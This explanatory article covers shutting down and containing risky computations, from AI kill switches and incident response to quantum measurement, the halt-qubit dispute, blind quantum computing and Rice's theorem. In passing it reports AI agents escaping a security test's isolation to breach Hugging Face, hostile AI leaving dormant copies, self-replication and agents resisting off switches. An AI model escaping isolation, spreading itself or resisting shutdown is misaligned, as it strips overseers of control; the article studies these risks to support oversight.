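# Emergency shutdown and containment of high-risk computational experiments, including quantum processors

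## What it takes to stop a running computation

Emergency shutdown, in computing, is the deliberate, rapid ending of a program that somebody believes is causing harm or is about to. Refineries and chemical plants have long had such procedures, and lawmakers in the United States have recently proposed them for artificial intelligence (AI). An operator who stops a factory press can see that it has stopped, but nobody can tell what a large AI model will do next by looking inside it, and measuring a quantum processor mid-calculation generally spoils the result. Stopping such a machine therefore raises three separate questions: whether people can end the computation, whether they can examine it first, and whether they can resume it afterwards. The claim that a running quantum processor is hard to halt conflates these questions.

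A *halt* is any deliberate end to a running computation, whether or not anyone can resume it. An *abort* discards the computation's state, meaning all the values it holds at that moment, while a *pause* keeps the state so the run can continue later. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the state from which operators can restart, so a crash loses only the work done since the last checkpoint. A *kill switch* is a mechanism built in advance to halt a system quickly in an emergency. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji point out in *AI Kill Switches* that it may be narrow, disconnecting one chip, or broad, disconnecting a whole data centre, which may disrupt much harmless work.

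*Isolation* limits what a system can reach or affect while it runs, for example by denying it a network connection. *Containment* is isolation plus the means to keep a failure from spreading. Neither ends the computation, and an isolated program can run indefinitely. Usage varies. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses "containment" for whatever stops an ongoing incident, up to shutting down networks and power supplies, and much of that is halting in the sense above.

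### The five steps of an emergency halt

Any emergency halt has five steps: a person or instrument detects the problem, someone decides to act, operators carry out the stop, they verify that it worked, and they prevent a restart. The last two are easy to forget, and factory safety rules emphasize them. *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, a rule from the US federal workplace-safety agency, OSHA, aims to protect people who service machines from unexpected start-up. OSHA inspectors ask employers for written procedures that cover shutting down the equipment, isolating it, locking it out (typically with a padlock on the switch), releasing stored energy and verifying the isolation.

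Computer security has its own sequence of steps. A 2012 guide from NIST, the American standards institute, listed preparation, detection and analysis, containment, eradication and recovery, and a final review. In April 2025 NIST finalised a replacement, for which it had drawn up a shorter cycle of detecting, responding and recovering (NIST, 2025). Gruetzemacher adapts the older guide to AI and lists detection, verification, response and recovery. His verification step comes before the response and checks whether the incident is real, while the factory inspector's comes after the switch and checks whether the machine is off. An emergency plan needs both checks, and the first belongs to the step of deciding.

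Even when monitoring detects a problem, staff may wrongly decide not to stop the computation. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by AI programs in a test, but on-call staff concluded that the test need not stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI now requires responders to pause such activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports. Few such rules exist across the industry. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

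A hypothetical case shows why the slowest step matters most. Suppose a program starts sending harmful commands at midnight and the damage becomes irreversible after 45 minutes. Safety engineers call this interval, from the start of a fault to the harm it causes if nobody intervenes, the process safety time. Monitoring raises an alarm after 10 minutes, staff take 40 minutes to decide, and the stop command takes 10 seconds to work. The columns on the right show what happens if the company improves only one step.

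| | Original | Stop command ten times faster | Detection twice as fast | Decision twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | 10 min | 10 min | 5 min | 10 min |
| Deciding | 40 min | 40 min | 40 min | 20 min |
| Carrying out the stop | 10 s | 1 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| Program ends after | 50 min 10 s | 50 min 1 s | 45 min 10 s | 30 min 10 s |

Only the quicker decision, shown in the last column, stops the program within the limit. A better switch would have saved only nine seconds. If verification takes another five minutes and finds that the stop failed, staff would still have almost ten minutes for a second attempt. A half-hour rule like OpenAI's would end the program after 40 minutes and 10 seconds, which is within the limit but leaves no time for a second attempt.

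Stopping a running computation is not always quick. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. It also finds that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it.

Computing centres often want jobs to restart because hardware fails regularly in large installations. Their scheduling software commonly relaunches failed jobs automatically, so an operator who kills a job without also cancelling it in the scheduler may stop it for only a few minutes. Gruetzemacher makes a similar point about hostile AI systems. Responders who relax containment before removing the threat end up back where they started, and a hostile system may have left dormant copies elsewhere.

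### How a quantum processor runs

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum processor uses *qubits*, physical systems such as tiny superconducting circuits or single charged atoms. A qubit's state consists of two numbers called amplitudes, *a* for the outcome 0 and *b* for the outcome 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |*a*|² and 1 with probability |*b*|². If neither amplitude is zero, the qubit is in a *superposition*. Amplitudes are complex numbers and can be negative, so the amplitudes of different routes to the same outcome can cancel or reinforce each other. A quantum algorithm is a sequence of operations, called gates, that makes the amplitudes of wrong answers tend to cancel.

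A group of qubits has one amplitude for each possible string of 0s and 1s. Three qubits have eight amplitudes, and *n* qubits have 2ⁿ, which is about a million billion for 50 qubits. Some of these joint states are *entangled*, which means that describing each qubit separately doesn't fully describe the joint state. For example, two qubits can have amplitude 1/√2 for each of the strings 00 and 11, and zero for 01 and 10. Each qubit then gives 0 or 1 with equal probability when measured, but the two results always agree.

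Measurement returns a single string and destroys the superposition. *Tangling with the Entangled* (Cruise and Oates, 2025), an introduction for safety engineers, describes a three-qubit calculation in which 100 is the most likely result, 010 and 011 are reasonably likely, and every string is possible. One run would prove little, so operators prepare the qubits, apply the gates, measure, and start again from the beginning, often thousands of times, and then count the results. Each repetition is called a *shot*.

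On a superconducting machine, a gate is a microwave pulse that ordinary electronics send to a particular qubit, rather than a part of the chip, as an adding circuit is in an ordinary processor. A conventional computer holds the list of pulses, so the program is stored outside the quantum part of the machine. This arrangement complicates fault detection because, as Cruise and Oates note, a defective gate can go unnoticed until a program performs that operation on that particular qubit.

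Qubits are also fragile. *Decoherence* is the loss of a quantum state through uncontrolled interaction with its surroundings, and the *coherence time* is the typical time for which a qubit keeps its state, commonly a fraction of a millisecond for superconducting circuits. Longer calculations need *error correction*, which spreads the information of one reliable "logical" qubit over many physical ones. The electronics repeatedly run checks that reveal errors without revealing the information itself, and then compensate for the errors. Cruise and Oates report predictions that each logical qubit will need 100 to 1,000 physical ones. An error-corrected machine could hold a quantum state far longer than any single qubit can, but only while the electronics kept measuring and correcting.

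The no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics rules out any process that copies an arbitrary unknown quantum state, and Cruise and Oates conclude that users cannot protect a quantum calculation by checkpointing it (saving its state partway through). An operator who aborts a job in the middle of a shot loses that shot. The results of earlier shots are ordinary data, so the operator can keep them and run the remaining shots later.

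### How a large AI system runs

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called *weights*, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set the weights by *training*, in which a program feeds the model examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights slightly, repeating this over weeks or months on thousands of chips. Because chips fail, the program regularly saves a checkpoint containing the weights and the other data needed to resume. If it saves every hour, halting the run loses at most an hour of work. Pausing a training run is therefore routine, unlike pausing a quantum calculation.

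A restart is hard to prevent because a checkpoint is a file, and anyone who obtains it and enough chips can run the model. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) warns that the spread of models could make them impossible to control, and treats security measures and limits on open release as essential to most plans for a halt. Engineers who have the file can print every weight, and copy and study the model, but still be unable to predict its behaviour in general.

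After training, a company loads copies of the model's weights onto many servers, which answer users' requests; engineers call this *inference*. Each copy runs separately, so the others keep running when one is stopped. Many systems now also run as *agents*. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* explains that an agent combines a model with a harness, which is software that connects the model to files, accounts and other programs and determines which actions it can take. Ordering an agent to stop achieves little if it keeps its access to those tools. The article recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop and then checks that they have lost access and are doing nothing. It recommends including agents that work as a team.

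"Shutting down an AI system" can refer to quite different acts. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down. A company under an emergency order would have to preserve the weights and operating records and confirm that it had carried out the order, and the government would then verify that it had complied. Such a shutdown preserves the model, but it may not preserve the tasks that agents were working on, and it does not undo what they have already done on other people's machines.

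### Which computations people have called high-risk

Most current concern is about frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, during training, testing and use. Somani and colleagues define *loss of control* as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Gruetzemacher distinguishes an AI that deliberately undermines its operators from accidents without that intent, for example when many agents interact faster than people can intervene. Part of this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got around the isolation of a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The catastrophic cases, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, are still conjecture.

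Self-spreading programs are the best documented danger. Computer worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine without human help, have disrupted networks since the 1980s, and stopping a worm on one machine leaves its copies running on others. An AI system that spread its own weights this way would be much harder to stop. Somani and colleagues list autonomous replication among the warning signs that researchers have identified in advanced models, which is evidence that the ability is developing, not that an outbreak has occurred.

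The most concrete worry about quantum computers is codebreaking. Cruise and Oates write that a large enough machine could break widely used encryption within hours. An attacker could then forge commands or software updates for safety equipment. No existing machine can do this, but states are reportedly already collecting encrypted data, hoping to read it later. Schiffer (2022), in *Quantum computers as an amplifier for existential risk*, thinks codebreaking is unlikely to have much effect on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or irrecoverable collapse), partly because replacement encryption methods exist.

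Schiffer worries about *digital quantum simulation*, the use of a quantum computer to work out how molecules and materials behave. The amount of data needed to describe a molecule exactly grows exponentially with its size, so ordinary computers can't handle large molecules this way, but a quantum computer might. He argues first that human-made risks are already too high to sustain, so a tool that speeds up technology without improving our control of it makes matters worse. Second, more people might attempt gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus to learn what would make it more contagious or lethal, if simulation replaced some of the laboratory steps. Third, an AI system with harmful goals could rent a quantum computer over the internet and do research that would otherwise require human chemists.

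These arguments vary in strength. The general one applies to anything that accelerates research, so it gives little reason to single out quantum processors. Schiffer calls the two scenarios hypothetical, names no algorithm for the virus work, and refers readers to an analysis of why engineering a pandemic is harder than non-experts think. He also acknowledges that simulation could speed up work on vaccines and on catalysts that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and could replace experiments with live pathogens that might escape. He still gives the risks more weight because there is no second chance after an existential catastrophe. The machines he has in mind would have more than 1,000 logical qubits. He cautiously cites an extrapolation that gives even odds of reaching that size in the 2040s.

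In all of these quantum cases, the harm comes from how someone uses the answer, not from the run itself. Halting the run helps only if it happens before the operators have measured enough shots to obtain the answer. After that, the answer is in an ordinary file, and controlling who may submit a job and who receives the output matters more than any shutdown switch.

A conjectural risk may still deserve attention if the possible harm is large enough. Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, recalls a dispute about whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth. Even a bound as low as 2 × 10⁻⁵ on the probability, multiplied by the world's population, gives an expected loss of about 100,000 lives. Kent adds that such calculations can mislead, since countless tiny probabilities of enormous harm would paralyse any decision. He asks for a lower bound on the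 probability and a comparison with rival risks. Schiffer gives no probability for either of his scenarios, so that comparison is not yet possible.

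## Whether a quantum computation can be inspected or halted from within

Operators who suspect a running program usually want to inspect it before they halt it. With a conventional program, they can copy the memory and study the copy while the original keeps running. Quantum mechanics prevents them from copying a quantum program's state or inspecting it without disturbing it. It also makes it awkward for the program to signal that it has finished, but operators can still halt it.

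### Why looking disturbs a quantum state

Physicists write a qubit with amplitudes *a* and *b* as *a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩, where |0⟩ and |1⟩ are the states that always give the results 0 and 1 when measured. Measuring the qubit leaves it in |0⟩ if the result is 0 and in |1⟩ if the result is 1. The original amplitudes are lost, and measuring again only repeats the first result. The observer learns very little about the original state, since a result of 0 rules out only |1⟩.

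A gentler instrument would not help. The *overlap* of two states is a number that is 0 when a measurement can tell them apart with certainty and 1 when they are identical. Quantum evolution never changes it. Suppose an instrument could examine a qubit in either of two states without changing it, while the instrument's pointer moved to a position that depended on the state. Let *s* be the overlap of the two qubit states and *m* the overlap of the two final pointer positions. The overlap of the two possible states of qubit and instrument together is *s* before the examination and *s* × *m* afterwards. These must be equal, so unless *s* is 0, *m* must be 1. The pointer then ends in the same position in both cases and gives no information about the qubit's state.

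The states |0⟩ and (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, for example, have an overlap of about 0.71, so any instrument that helps to tell them apart disturbs at least one of them. But |0⟩ and |1⟩ have zero overlap, so an instrument can read a qubit that is definitely in one or the other without disturbing it.

Engineers can learn an unknown quantum state through a procedure called tomography. Perrier and Bennett (2025) note in *Quantum AGI*, a theoretical paper about AI on quantum hardware, that tomography is resource-intensive and needs many identically prepared systems. A full description is practical only for small machines. A less demanding check is to run the same program many times, stop each run at the gate of interest and measure there. This gives a statistical picture of what the program does at that point, but it uses up every run measured.

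### Why a checkpoint cannot hold an arbitrary quantum state

The no-cloning theorem closes the other route, which is to copy the state and examine the copy. Its proof is short. Suppose that some operation *U* could copy any qubit onto a blank one that starts in |0⟩. For the two basic states this would mean

*U*|0⟩|0⟩ = |0⟩|0⟩ and *U*|1⟩|0⟩ = |1⟩|1⟩.

Quantum operations are linear: the result for a superposition is the corresponding superposition of the results. These two equations therefore determine what *U* does to every other state:

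*U*(*a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩)|0⟩ = *a*|0⟩|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩|1⟩.

Two genuine copies would instead be

(*a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩)(*a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩) = *a*²|0⟩|0⟩ + *ab*|0⟩|1⟩ + *ab*|1⟩|0⟩ + *b*²|1⟩|1⟩.

The two expressions agree only if *ab* = 0, so *U* copies |0⟩ and |1⟩ but fails on every superposition. When the amplitudes are equal, *U* produces the entangled pair from the earlier example, so an engineer who measured the supposed copy would disturb the original.

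The theorem rules out a checkpoint of an arbitrary intermediate state, but an operator can still move the state into other qubits. In principle, the operator could pause a computation by storing its state in a quantum memory for as long as error correction kept the memory working, though there would be no second copy. An operator can also rebuild a state from a known gate list, which is an ordinary file, by running it again from the start, provided that no measurement along the way sent the program down a random path. A computation that nobody has measured can also be reversed. *Halting in quantum Turing computation* (Fouché, Heidema and colleagues, 2007) points out that applying the inverse operation *n* times after *n* steps recovers the input.

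Perrier and Bennett also conclude that a hypothetical AI whose memory is itself a quantum state could not copy that state, or read out its own program, edit it and write it back. This would remove one danger of conventional AI models, whose weights can spread as files. But the protection covers only what the system holds in unknown quantum states, and developers of quantum machine learning commonly keep the adjustable parameters in conventional memory, where anyone with access can copy them. The idea is also far from practical. Perrier and Bennett note that current hardware loses its quantum state much faster than an agent typically interacts with its surroundings.

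### The dispute over the halt qubit

Users of a quantum program need to know when the answer is ready, but checking too early could spoil it. Theorists say a program "halts" when it reaches its own end. "Finish" is a clearer word for this, since an operator can also impose a halt.

The debate concerns *quantum Turing machines*. A Turing machine, Alan Turing's 1936 model of a computer, has a head that moves along an endless tape, reads one symbol at a time and follows a finite list of rules about what to write, where to move and when to halt. The quantum version can be in a superposition of many configurations, or *branches*. A fixed operation *U* advances every branch by one step. *U* must be *unitary*, meaning it is reversible and preserves the overlap between any two states.

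David Deutsch's 1985 model of a quantum computer includes an extra qubit, the halt qubit, that signals when the program has finished. It starts in |0⟩, and the program sets it to |1⟩ on finishing and otherwise leaves it alone. Deutsch claimed that an outside observer could check this qubit periodically without affecting the machine, as Ozawa recounts in *Quantum Nondemolition Monitoring of Universal Quantum Computers*. The claim holds if all branches of the computation finish at the same step, because the halt qubit is then always definitely |0⟩ or |1⟩.

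In 1997 J. M. Myers objected that different branches may need different numbers of steps. Take a machine that starts in an equal superposition of two inputs, A and B. Branch A finishes at step 3 with |0⟩ in an answer qubit, and branch B finishes at step 5 with |1⟩. After step 4 the state of the machine is

(1/√2) |answer 0⟩|halt 1⟩ + (1/√2) |B unfinished⟩|halt 0⟩.

The halt qubit is now entangled with the rest of the machine. An observer who measures it at this moment gets 1 half the time, which leaves

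|answer 0⟩|halt 1⟩,

and gets 0 half the time, which leaves

|B unfinished⟩|halt 0⟩.

In the latter case, branch B finishes at step 5 with the answer |1⟩. Either way, the superposition of the two answers never forms.

The loss matters if the algorithm was going to combine the answers. Suppose the next operation is a Hadamard gate, which turns |0⟩ into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |1⟩ into (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. If the superposition (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 is intact, the gate gives the result 0 an amplitude of ½ + ½ = 1 and the result 1 an amplitude of ½ − ½ = 0. The two routes to the result 1 cancel, so the machine always returns 0. After the measurement at step 4, only one route to each result remains, so nothing cancels and the machine returns 0 or 1 with equal probability.

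Ozawa replied in 1998 that monitoring changes the state but not the output. He assumed that the machine no longer changes a branch's halt qubit or tape once that branch has finished, and proved that each output then has the same probability whether an observer checks the halt qubit after every step or only once at the end. Fouché and colleagues give a short version of the argument. If the machine has finished with probability *p*, and the unfinished part has probability *q* of finishing at the next step, an observer who checks both times finds a finished machine with total probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*. Without the first check, the newly finished part joins the part that finished earlier, and the two could interfere only if they overlapped. They did not overlap before the step, and a unitary step cannot make them overlap, so the probabilities add up to the same total. In the example, an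 observer who reads the answer qubit at step 5 finds 0 half the time and 1 half the time, with or without a check at step 4.

Linden and Popescu answered in *The Halting Problem for Quantum Computers* that Ozawa's scheme is unitary only for machines that never finish. A reversible step cannot both turn the last working state into the final state and leave the final state unchanged, because the final state would then have two predecessors. Something must therefore keep changing after the machine finishes, and Ozawa's rules allowed only the head to do so. If the head moves one cell to the right at every step after finishing, each finished configuration already has a finished predecessor, with the same tape and the head one cell to the left. No unfinished configuration can then lead to it. Linden and Popescu proved that every rule of this type fails in the same way.

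They gave more weight to another objection, which no repair of the rules removes. Let the machine have an extra register that counts the steps since the end, so that something can keep changing. At step 5, when both branches of the example have finished, the state is

(1/√2) |answer 0⟩|count 2⟩ + (1/√2) |answer 1⟩|count 0⟩.

The counts stay two apart from then on, so the counter distinguishes the branches as completely as a measurement would. The Hadamard gate therefore yields 0 and 1 equally often, even if nobody measures the halt qubit.

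| Case | Chance of 0 after the Hadamard gate | Chance of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both branches finish at step 5, with or without a check at step 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Branches finish at steps 3 and 5, no check | 50% | 50% |
| Branches finish at steps 3 and 5, check at step 4 | 50% | 50% |

Myers was right that the interference is missing, but the observer does not cause this, as Ozawa argued. Shi's *Remarks on Universal Quantum Computer* compares the situation to the double-slit experiment, where information about which slit a particle went through destroys the interference pattern. Shi adds that the problem need not arise if the program can be tailored to each input, but finds no proof that the universal machine Deutsch described exists.

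Ozawa replied in *Quantum Turing Machines* that only the part of the tape that holds the output has to stay fixed. The other cells can keep changing, which makes the scheme consistent with unitarity. This refutes the objection that his machines never finish, but it does not restore the interference.

Later in 1998, Kieu and Danos made a stronger claim in *The halting problem for universal quantum computers*. They argued that no universal quantum computer can finish, if finishing means that the result stays unchanged from some step onwards. Their argument treats the finished states as a region that a computation may enter but never leave. This argument is sound for a closed machine with a finite number of states, because a reversible step never sends two states to the same state. If the step keeps all the finished states within the region, they fill it, and no state from outside can enter.

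An endless tape changes this. Suppose a marker moves one cell to the right at each step along a row of cells numbered from minus infinity to plus infinity. The motion is reversible. If the cells from 0 upwards count as finished, a marker that starts at −3 enters the finished region after three steps and stays there for ever. Fouché and colleagues identified the gap in Kieu and Danos's proof, which assumes that the finished states fill the whole region again after each step. In this example, nothing in the region moves into cell 0. *Irreversibility in the Halting Problem of Quantum Computer*, by Shalyt-Margolin, Strazhev and Tregubovich, uses the same set-up to argue that finishing is irreversible, and the marker is a counterexample to that claim too.

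Kieu and Danos also say their result does not cover machines that finish only with some probability. Fouché and colleagues accept such machines and therefore consider Deutsch's scheme valid. However, their own version of it freezes the whole tape, so Linden and Popescu's theorem applies to it unless Ozawa's repair is added.

### What later work settled

Designers can avoid the difficulty by using only programs whose branches finish together. Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani built this condition into their definition when they developed the complexity theory of quantum Turing machines in the 1990s. In *On Halting Process of Quantum Turing Machine*, Miyadera and Ohya proved in 2003 that no algorithm can tell for every machine and input whether the condition holds. Their proof uses a machine with two branches, one running an arbitrary conventional program and the other running a program that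 never finishes. This machine meets the condition only if the first program never finishes either, so a general test would solve the classical halting problem, which Turing had shown to be unsolvable.

Designers can still guarantee the condition for particular programs. *On Quantum Turing Machine Halting Deterministically* (2012) defines a class of machines whose branches all take the same number of steps. *Quantum Register Machine* (2024) describes earlier work that inserts meaningless symbols to synchronize branches. In the example above, this would delay branch A until step 5.

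Guerrini, Martini and Masini (2017), in *Quantum Turing Machines Computations and Measurements*, accept that branches finish at different times and make the counter part of the machine's definition. An observer can then measure the output at any time, even repeatedly, without changing the overall probabilities. The probability of finding any given output never decreases as the run continues, and the result of an endless computation is the limit of these probabilities. Guerrini and colleagues acknowledge that the counter suppresses interference between results that arrive after different numbers of steps, so the drawback Linden and Popescu identified remains. An observer of an unfinished run also cannot generally tell whether the probability of finding some output will ever approach 1.

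A universal machine that runs for as long as necessary poses a further problem. Bernstein and Vazirani's universal machine simulates any other for a number of steps that the user sets in advance. A user who doesn't know how many steps are needed would have to try 100, reset the machine, try 200, and so on. Fouché and colleagues observe that checking the halt qubit after one attempt may collapse the state and prevent the user from recovering the input for the next. The input is lost only if it was an unknown superposition, since a user who knows how to prepare it can do so again.

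In *Quantum Iterative Deepening with an application to the Halting problem*, Tarrataca and Wichert (2015) report that Müller found a universal machine that imitates any other until that machine finishes, though under a strict definition that excludes many inputs. They propose fixing the number of steps and using Grover's search algorithm, which raises the amplitudes of wanted results, to find any branches that finish within that limit. If there are none, they raise the limit and search again.

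### Why working machines avoid the problem

Existing quantum processors run *circuits*, which are lists of gates whose length the programmer normally fixes beforehand. Conventional electronics count the steps, so nobody has to measure the qubits to find out whether the computation has finished. This external clock also removes the obstacle that Linden and Popescu found. Their argument assumes that the machine contains everything relevant and repeats one operation forever. External electronics can apply a different gate at each step, or none, and leaving a qubit alone is reversible. Branch A could wait for two steps without a counter inside the machine recording the wait, and the two routes to the result 1 would still cancel.

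Shi similarly argues that the difficulty arises only for universal machines, and that a quantum computer built for one particular algorithm needs no halt qubit. The best-known quantum algorithms, Shor's for factoring numbers and Grover's for searching, do not need one. Miyadera and Ohya note that both finish with certainty at a particular step and never before it.

Some programs depend on measurements made while they run. The electronics can measure selected qubits and use the results to choose the next gates, or repeat a stage until a flag qubit reads 1. *What Can Postselection on Halting Decide?* (2026) uses a formal model in which a conventional control unit tests a flag qubit and, if the result is 1, measures an output qubit and finishes. The test still collapses any superposition that involves the flag. Programmers who use such a test therefore design the algorithm so that it doesn't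 need interference between the two outcomes.

### Cutting a program off

All the theorems about the halt qubit concern a program that signals its own end. They address whether a closed machine that follows one fixed rule can have an ending built into that rule. An operator who cuts the program off is not part of the rule. Fouché and colleagues note in a footnote that the steps go on indefinitely unless the operator stops the machine "physically, classically and externally".

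The operator can measure every qubit, stop sending control pulses or cancel the job. Any of these ends the computation, and losing the superposition matters only if someone needs the result. When Kieu and Danos write that a quantum computer "simply cannot halt", they mean that an idealised machine, left to itself, cannot preserve its output. Even if their proof were sound, it would not be evidence that a real machine is hard to switch off.

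Quantum mechanics does limit inspection and resumption. An operator who measures all the qubits partway through a suspicious run may learn very little about what the program was doing, and cannot resume the run from that point. The operator can get better evidence by reading the program's gate list.

### Blind quantum computing

*Blind quantum computing* is a family of protocols that let a client use somebody else's quantum computer without revealing the program, the data or the result, so the operator cannot see the gate list either. Anne Broadbent, Joseph Fitzsimons and Elham Kashefi proposed the best-known version in 2009.

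The client needs only a device that prepares single qubits and sends them to the machine's owner. The owner entangles them in a standard pattern that is the same for every program of a given size, and then measures them one after another. The program lies entirely in the angles of these measurements. An angle here describes which superpositions of |0⟩ and |1⟩ the measurement distinguishes. To hide an angle φ, the client prepares the qubit with a secret rotation θ, chosen at random from the eight multiples of 45 degrees. The client then tells the owner to measure at the angle

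φ + θ + *r* × 180°,

where *r* is a secret random bit. The rotation of the qubit cancels the θ in the instruction. If *r* is 1 the result comes out inverted, and the client flips it back.

If φ is 90°, θ is 135° and *r* is 1, the instruction is 405°, which is the same as 45°. Because θ was random, the owner was equally likely to receive any of the eight angles, whatever φ was. Examining the qubit also reveals nothing about φ. For any given instruction and any φ, the qubit is equally likely to be in either of two opposite states, one for each value of *r*, and an even mixture of two opposite states gives the same measurement results on average, whichever pair it comes from. The owner learns only an upper limit on the size of the computation.

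The owner therefore cannot tell a chemistry calculation from an attempt at codebreaking, except perhaps by its size. The client has to send instructions throughout the run, since later measurement angles depend on earlier results, and the owner can still halt the run by refusing to make the next measurement. An owner who wants to know what customers are running can refuse blind jobs and demand a readable gate list before each run.

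*Verification* protocols check that a quantum computer has carried out its instructions. In one method, the client hides trap qubits among the working ones. The client knows what result each trap should give, but the machine's owner cannot tell which qubits are traps, so a faulty machine or a dishonest owner will probably disturb some of them. Repeating the procedure can make an undetected error in the computation as unlikely as the client wishes. In 2018 Urmila Mahadev showed that a client without any quantum device can check the result by exchanging ordinary messages with the machine, assuming that a certain mathematical problem is too hard for quantum computers.

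These methods protect clients from owners, and they show only that a result is correct for the program the client chose. An outside inspector might adapt them by requiring the owner to declare a gate list and then checking the output against it. The inspector would still have to work out the declared program's purpose, and would learn nothing about other jobs on the same machine.

### An experiment that nobody may watch

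One proposed physics experiment would require a capable AI system to run unobserved. In 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner imagined a friend who measures a quantum system inside a sealed laboratory. The friend sees a definite result, while Wigner, outside the laboratory, describes the friend and the system together as being in a superposition. Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Rieffel proposed in 2023 that a human-level AI running on a large quantum computer could take the friend's role.

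In each run, a source would produce two entangled particles. The AI would observe one and form a thought about the result, while a distant experimenter measured the other. A second experimenter, in charge of the quantum computer, would then choose at random whether to ask the AI what it saw or to run the computation backwards. Running it backwards would erase the AI's memory of the result, and the experimenter would then measure the particle the AI had observed in a different way.

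Quantum theory predicts that, over many runs, the experimenters' results will be more strongly correlated than four philosophical assumptions allow. The assumptions are roughly that a free choice has no effect outside its own future, that thoughts depend on physical processes in a particular place, that one's own thoughts are absolutely real, and that the thoughts of a human-level AI are as real as a person's. If the experiment confirmed the prediction, at least one of these assumptions would have to be false.

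Reversing the computation works only if no trace of the AI's observation remains outside the computation. A log file or monitoring tool that recorded what the AI saw would distinguish the branches and destroy the interference, as the counter does in the worked example. The operators could halt a run at any moment and lose only that run, but they could not watch the AI's thoughts without spoiling the experiment. The experiment therefore requires unusually strict isolation, but this isolation would not make the AI safe to talk to in the runs where the experimenter asks for its result.

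The proposal assumes human-level AI and an error-corrected quantum computer large and fast enough to run it, and no existing quantum processor comes close. If developers first built the AI for conventional hardware, they could test it there with full access to its memory before moving it to the quantum machine.

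## Predicting and interrupting AI programs

No method can predict in every case what a conventional program will do, even with full access to it. Some researchers conclude that nobody could contain a *superintelligence*, a hypothetical AI far more capable than the best human minds. But stopping a program with a timer or a power cut requires no prediction. It is harder to determine whether a capable AI agent would leave its off switch alone. Two mathematical models from 2016 address parts of this question.

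### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The dispute over the halt qubit was about how a quantum program signals that it has finished. The classical *halting problem* is to predict whether an ordinary program will ever finish. Running the program gives the answer if it finishes, but someone who has waited a year cannot tell an endless program from a slow one. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure gives the right answer for every program and every input.

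No checker can always tell whether a given program finishes on a given input. If one existed, a programmer could write a program *D* that reads the text of any program *p* and uses the checker to test whether *p* finishes when its input is its own text. *D* would loop forever if the checker returned yes and finish immediately if it returned no. When *D* is run on its own text, it therefore loops if the checker predicts that it finishes, and finishes if the checker predicts that it loops, so the checker is wrong either way.

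Theorists call a yes-or-no problem *undecidable* if no procedure solves every case. Individual cases can still be easy. For example, a program whose only instruction is to print a word will clearly finish.

In the early 1950s Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from finishing to behaviour in general. He proved that no general procedure can decide any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. The proof takes a property that an endless loop lacks (or the opposite property, if the loop has it) and a program *G* that has the chosen property. To find out whether program *T* finishes on input *I*, one writes a new program that runs *T* on *I*, ignores the result, and then does whatever *G* does. If *T* finishes, the new program behaves like *G* and has the property. Otherwise it behaves like an endless loop and lacks it. A general test for the property would therefore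 solve the halting problem.

Rice's theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting. He adds that the theorem does apply to safety, because safety depends on what a system does.

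### The argument that nobody can contain a superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues use this to make an argument about AI. They imagine an ideal control strategy that runs a program if and only if the program will not harm people. The strategy needs a function, Harm(*R*, *D*), that predicts whether program *R* will do harm given input *D*, the state of the world.

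"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" defines a program called HaltHarm, which runs an arbitrary program *T* on an input *I* and then harms people. *T* is cut off from the outside world while it runs, so it cannot do harm itself, and HaltHarm does harm exactly when *T* finishes. A program that could predict harm for every program would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

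To extend the argument from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligence could run any program on any input and that it has at least one harmful action available. One such system is enough for the proof, because predicting what it will do includes predicting every program it might run.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge disputed the conclusion a month later. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts that no procedure can judge every program, but points out that engineers need to judge only the ones they build. Similarly, mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers could also build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, which CSER doubts are necessary for solving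 difficult problems.

This last suggestion has become harder to follow, since today's coding agents routinely write and run new programs. The first point still stands. A company can also refuse to run any code that lacks a proof of safety. If the proofs are sound and the definition of harm is right, this filter never approves a harmful program, but it rejects many harmless ones. Rice's theorem rules out only a filter that rejects every harmful program and approves every harmless one.

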